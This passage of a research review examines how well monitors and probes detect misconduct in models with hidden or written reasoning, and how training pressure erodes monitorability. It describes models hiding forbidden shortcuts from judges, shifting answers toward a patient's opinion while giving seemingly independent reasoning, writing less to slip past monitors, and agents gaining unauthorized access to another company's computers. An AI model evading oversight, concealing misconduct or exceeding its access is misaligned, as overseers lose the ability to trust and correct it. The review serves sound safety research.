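| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

(The GSM8K and ECQA scores are worked out from the scores on new data and the reported changes, so they could be off by 0.01.)

In arithmetic, monitoring worked almost as well when the reasoning was hidden. The monitor that read written reasoning scored 0.92, and the logit lens and the probe came close to that on the latent models. Written reasoning helped the monitor because it often contradicted the answer. When the model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its own last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise.

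On common-sense questions, a model can write a plausible case for almost any answer. The corresponding mismatch was 26% against 7%, and written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in cases of reliance with reasoning from another question chosen at random, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so the monitor seems to depend on mismatches.

These results support the paper's conclusion that the task and access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. But the hint is always correct, because if it were wrong, an answer that matched it would reveal that the model had relied on it. A case therefore counts as reliance only if the model would have been wrong without the hint. A monitor could score well by recognizing which questions are too hard for the model, without detecting any use of the hint. The score of 0.87 for the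 model that doesn't reason, where the monitor has no reasoning to read, suggests this may partly explain the results.

The best monitor also read the activations at the answer rather than the hidden reasoning. When monitors could read only the hidden reasoning, probes did better than translated text on the latent models in arithmetic, and scores on common-sense questions were generally lower. Other researchers found that removing the hidden vectors doesn't reduce accuracy on such questions, so those vectors may have contained little worth monitoring. The performance of SIM-CoT's probe fell almost to chance on the new questions.

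Ferreira and colleagues tested one small base model and one kind of hint, which they had trained the model to rely on. They did not test looped models. CODI and SIM-CoT also learn from worked solutions instead of ratings of their own outputs. It is still unknown whether reliance on a hint would stay detectable after reinforcement learning on final results.

### Probes across many denoising steps

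A masked diffusion language model gives a probe more hidden states to read, because it processes the whole text again at every step. In D²-Monitor, Liu and colleagues trained probes to classify requests as safe or unsafe from the hidden states of four such models. The table shows F1 scores on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and is averaged here over the safe and unsafe classes.

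| Model | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, average of all steps | Best other probe | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 83.5 |

Averaging over all the steps helped on three of the four models, by one to three points. D²-Monitor gains more by using the steps to decide which requests need a closer look. At each step $s$, the linear probe's output lies at some distance $d_s$ from its boundary between safe and unsafe. The monitor counts the steps at which that distance is small,

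$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf 1\big[\,|d_s|<\tau\,\big].$$

If the distances are 0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.3, the count is 3. Requests with a high count go to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch of steps where the small distances occurred. The count predicts difficulty well, since the linear probe's F1 was about 30 points lower on the requests with the highest counts than on those with the lowest. The whole monitor uses fewer than a million parameters per request on average.

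Liu and colleagues call these steps hesitation, but the count shows only that the *probe* is close to its boundary, not that the model is undecided. Disguised attacks seem to bring the probe near that boundary more often. They made up 64% to 88% of the requests sent to the larger probe, compared with 47% of the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the larger probe by keeping the count low.

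D²-Monitor's labels describe whether the user's request is harmful, which is settled before the first denoising step. The steps therefore serve as repeated readings of the same prompt, and the monitor does not detect hidden misconduct. A similar monitor for images would correctly classify a request for a portrait of a tired nurse as safe, even if the early steps copied a private photograph. Detecting the copying would require examples in which someone had labeled the steps themselves.

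Even for requests, the probes lose accuracy on new data. After training on WildGuardMix, D²-Monitor scored between 71.6 and 75.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained as a safety classifier scored 80.4, although the two did about equally well on familiar data.

### How pressure on the output reaches the steps

Leaving the intermediate steps unrated doesn't leave them alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, found that training a model only on its outputs can still make its written reasoning less informative to a monitor. The credit rules explain why this can happen. If $z$ stands for the intermediate steps and $y$ for the output, the policy gradient is

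$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[r(y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The reward depends only on $y$, but it multiplies the term for $z$ as well.

Suppose a coding model sometimes takes a forbidden shortcut, and a judge reads only its final report. When the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the report tends to mention it too, and 60% of these reports pass. When the reasoning omits it, 90% pass. If both kinds of reasoning are equally common, the average pass rate is 75%, so reasoning that omits the shortcut gets an advantage of +0.15 and reasoning that mentions it gets −0.15. Training will therefore make the reasoning less likely to mention the shortcut, even though nobody rated the reasoning itself.

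Withholding credit from the steps would remove the first term, but the same network produces the steps and the output, so an update that makes reports more guarded changes weights that also produce the reasoning. In latent reasoning, the gradient passes directly from the output into the hidden vectors. In image generation, the final picture is the last state, so there is no boundary between steps and output to protect.

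This pressure has limits. If a model can't complete a difficult task without certain intermediate work, leaving that work out lowers the reward, so training will preserve the work. If candor makes no difference to the output, its exact advantage is zero, as the equal-outcome argument predicts. The danger is greatest when the informative part of a step is unnecessary for the task and makes a bad verdict more likely.

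### The dilemma of rating intermediate states

The obvious remedy is to rate the steps too, but this creates a problem of its own:

1. If training doesn't rate the intermediate steps, it favors helpful ones, whether or not they are acceptable.
2. If training does rate them, it favors steps that get good ratings.
3. A monitor can object only to what it detects, so some unacceptable steps will get good ratings.
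4. Where misconduct pays, training will therefore shift it toward forms that the monitor misses.
5. So the developer has either steps that nobody steers or a monitor that nobody can rely on.

The fourth premise is the one most open to doubt. Let an unacceptable step raise the expected final score by $b$, and let the trainer subtract $c$ whenever the monitor objects. If the monitor objects to this kind of step with probability $q$ and to acceptable steps with probability $f$, the unacceptable step still pays when

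$$b>c\,(q-f).$$

With $b=0.10$, $c=0.5$ and $f=0.05$, a blatant form of misconduct that the monitor catches 90% of the time raises the expected penalty by 0.425. This exceeds $b$, so training suppresses it. An inconspicuous form caught 10% of the time raises the expected penalty by only 0.025, so training favors it. If 90% of the misconduct is blatant at the start and the rest is inconspicuous, the monitor catches 82% of all misconduct. That share falls to 10% once only the inconspicuous form remains. Total misconduct may have fallen, but the drop in alarms no longer shows by how much.

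A penalty above 2 would have suppressed both forms. Rating the steps can therefore work if the monitor detects even the least visible misconduct more often than it raises false alarms. If the detection rate $q$ for some form of misconduct is no higher than the false-alarm rate $f$, no penalty will remove it. The dilemma is a risk for hidden vectors, where monitors are weak and may do worse on unfamiliar data, but it does not necessarily arise with all feedback on steps.

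OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on written reasoning would degrade monitorability, and still aims not to grade it.

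### Possible ways out

One suggestion is to rate only a random sample of runs, which saves labor but leaves the same incentive at a lower strength. If the sampled fraction is $s$, the expected penalty becomes $s\,c\,(q-f)$. Rating 1% of runs with a penalty a hundred times as large would restore the original average and add noise. The monitor is no more reliable on the unrated runs, because the same model produces them. Sampling protects the monitor only to the extent that it reduces the penalty's influence on the model.

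Training against one monitor and auditing with another is more promising. The second monitor stays useful as long as it catches some of what the first misses, so two probes trained on the same labels would be a poor choice. The developer also has to limit how often the audit influences training. Someone who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms in the audit has selected against the second monitor, though this applies much weaker pressure than thousands of gradient updates.

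Keeping every monitor out of training may not be enough. OpenAI measured how well Astra could follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model with more control over that text could more easily mislead someone who reads it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that the reasoning was not directly graded to a significant extent.

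Supervised decoders are meant to make hidden states readable from the start. SIM-CoT tests this directly, and its decoder hardly improved detection. On common-sense questions, it translated every vector into the same uninformative phrase. Such a decoder learns to produce the steps of a reference solution, which may differ from the steps the model took. The drafts that LSRL grades have a similar weakness, since they show what the model would write if it stopped. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes another way to turn activations into text. The company uses it to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. If developers keep such a translator out of training, training does not directly reward the model for how its activations are translated.

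Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding written reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's own output. This needs no labels and no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to deceive. The quantity is the mutual information

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z),$$

the amount by which reading the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor.

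This is the best answer to the dilemma so far, but it covers only misconduct that affects the output. Reasoning can predict a finished portrait perfectly without mentioning the photograph it was based on. The formula doesn't require plain language either, because a reversible code contains the same information as the text it replaces. Hidden vectors already determine much of the answer, so a high value wouldn't show that a person could read them.

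Interventions test hidden states without relying on an interpretation of them. An experimenter changes a state and observes whether the result changes, as in the study that replaced a chess model's thoughts with random vectors and found no loss in performance. This can expose a decoder that gives a convincing account of vectors the model ignores. But the test only shows that a state affects the result, and a harmful plan can pass it too. Rewarding models for states that pass would train them to rely on their hidden reasoning without ensuring that the reasoning is acceptable. Interventions therefore work best as a check on other monitors.

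### What developers measure and promise

OpenAI's card for Astra compares monitors that read the written reasoning, monitors that see only actions and outputs, and monitors that see everything. The tests come from *Monitoring monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, who also found that asking a model follow-up questions gives monitors more information to use. The score combines how often a monitor detects the property it is looking for with how often it correctly reports that the property is absent.

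Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol with monitors that read the reasoning, and generally lower with those that see everything. It scored higher with monitors that see only actions, but in one test this was because it hid its misconduct less skillfully. Most of the difference in the lower scores came from Astra's shorter, sometimes empty reasoning, but some remained when the reasoning was equally long. On a set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Ferreira and colleagues' small model did much the same on common-sense questions.

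Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor then missed some attacks that it had always caught before. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack. The experimenters had instructed Astra to carry out these attacks, so the result concerns its ability to escape notice, not how often it misbehaves. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk lies mainly in tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

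Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in the card, suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this kind of ability to better text prediction in pretraining and to some architecture changes. It adds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write.

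OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It gives no number for the limit but says it will share more. It is also studying activation-based monitors and ways to train models to report their own misconduct. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that no promising backup exists yet, and probe results give little reason to disagree.

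Developers are already expected to do some reporting. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Its co-authors came from several leading laboratories and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request for evaluations into a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator.

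### Whether to restrict latent reasoning

The case for restricting hidden reasoning is that developers who adopt it give up a working way to monitor models before a replacement exists. A model's actions alone seldom reveal whether it failed at a task or deliberately underperformed, but its visible reasoning sometimes does. Probes and decoders for hidden reasoning have not yet been shown to work on large models trained by reinforcement learning.

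Hashim reports that some researchers think no company should sacrifice any monitorability for performance, because competitors will follow. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, base their argument on accountability. They point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argue that such systems must remain open to scrutiny.

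Opponents can reply that looped models get more performance from a smaller, cheaper network, and that written reasoning was never a full record of how a model reaches its answer. In masked diffusion models, for example, the answer may settle before the reasoning that seems to support it. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that a developer with access to activations loses less oversight than one might fear, at least in small models.

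Another objection is that hidden computation is a matter of degree. Every language model does some computation between one word and the next, and looping adds more. A model with 60 layers that runs 30 of them three times has an effective depth of 120. Pachocki defended Astra by saying that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is relevant, but it doesn't measure how much a model can do before it writes something down. Astra's tenfold gain in tasks done without writing suggests that this amount can grow much faster than depth.

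A ban on looping would therefore be too narrow. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models can do more without written reasoning as their base models get better at predicting text, whatever their architecture. A limit on what a model can do without writing would cover both looping and better prediction, and developers could test for it before release. But it would also hold back models' general ability, because the same improvement in prediction makes them better at nearly everything else. draganover asks only that all the leading laboratories publish how the ability to work without written reasoning grows with the quality of their base models, as OpenAI has done.
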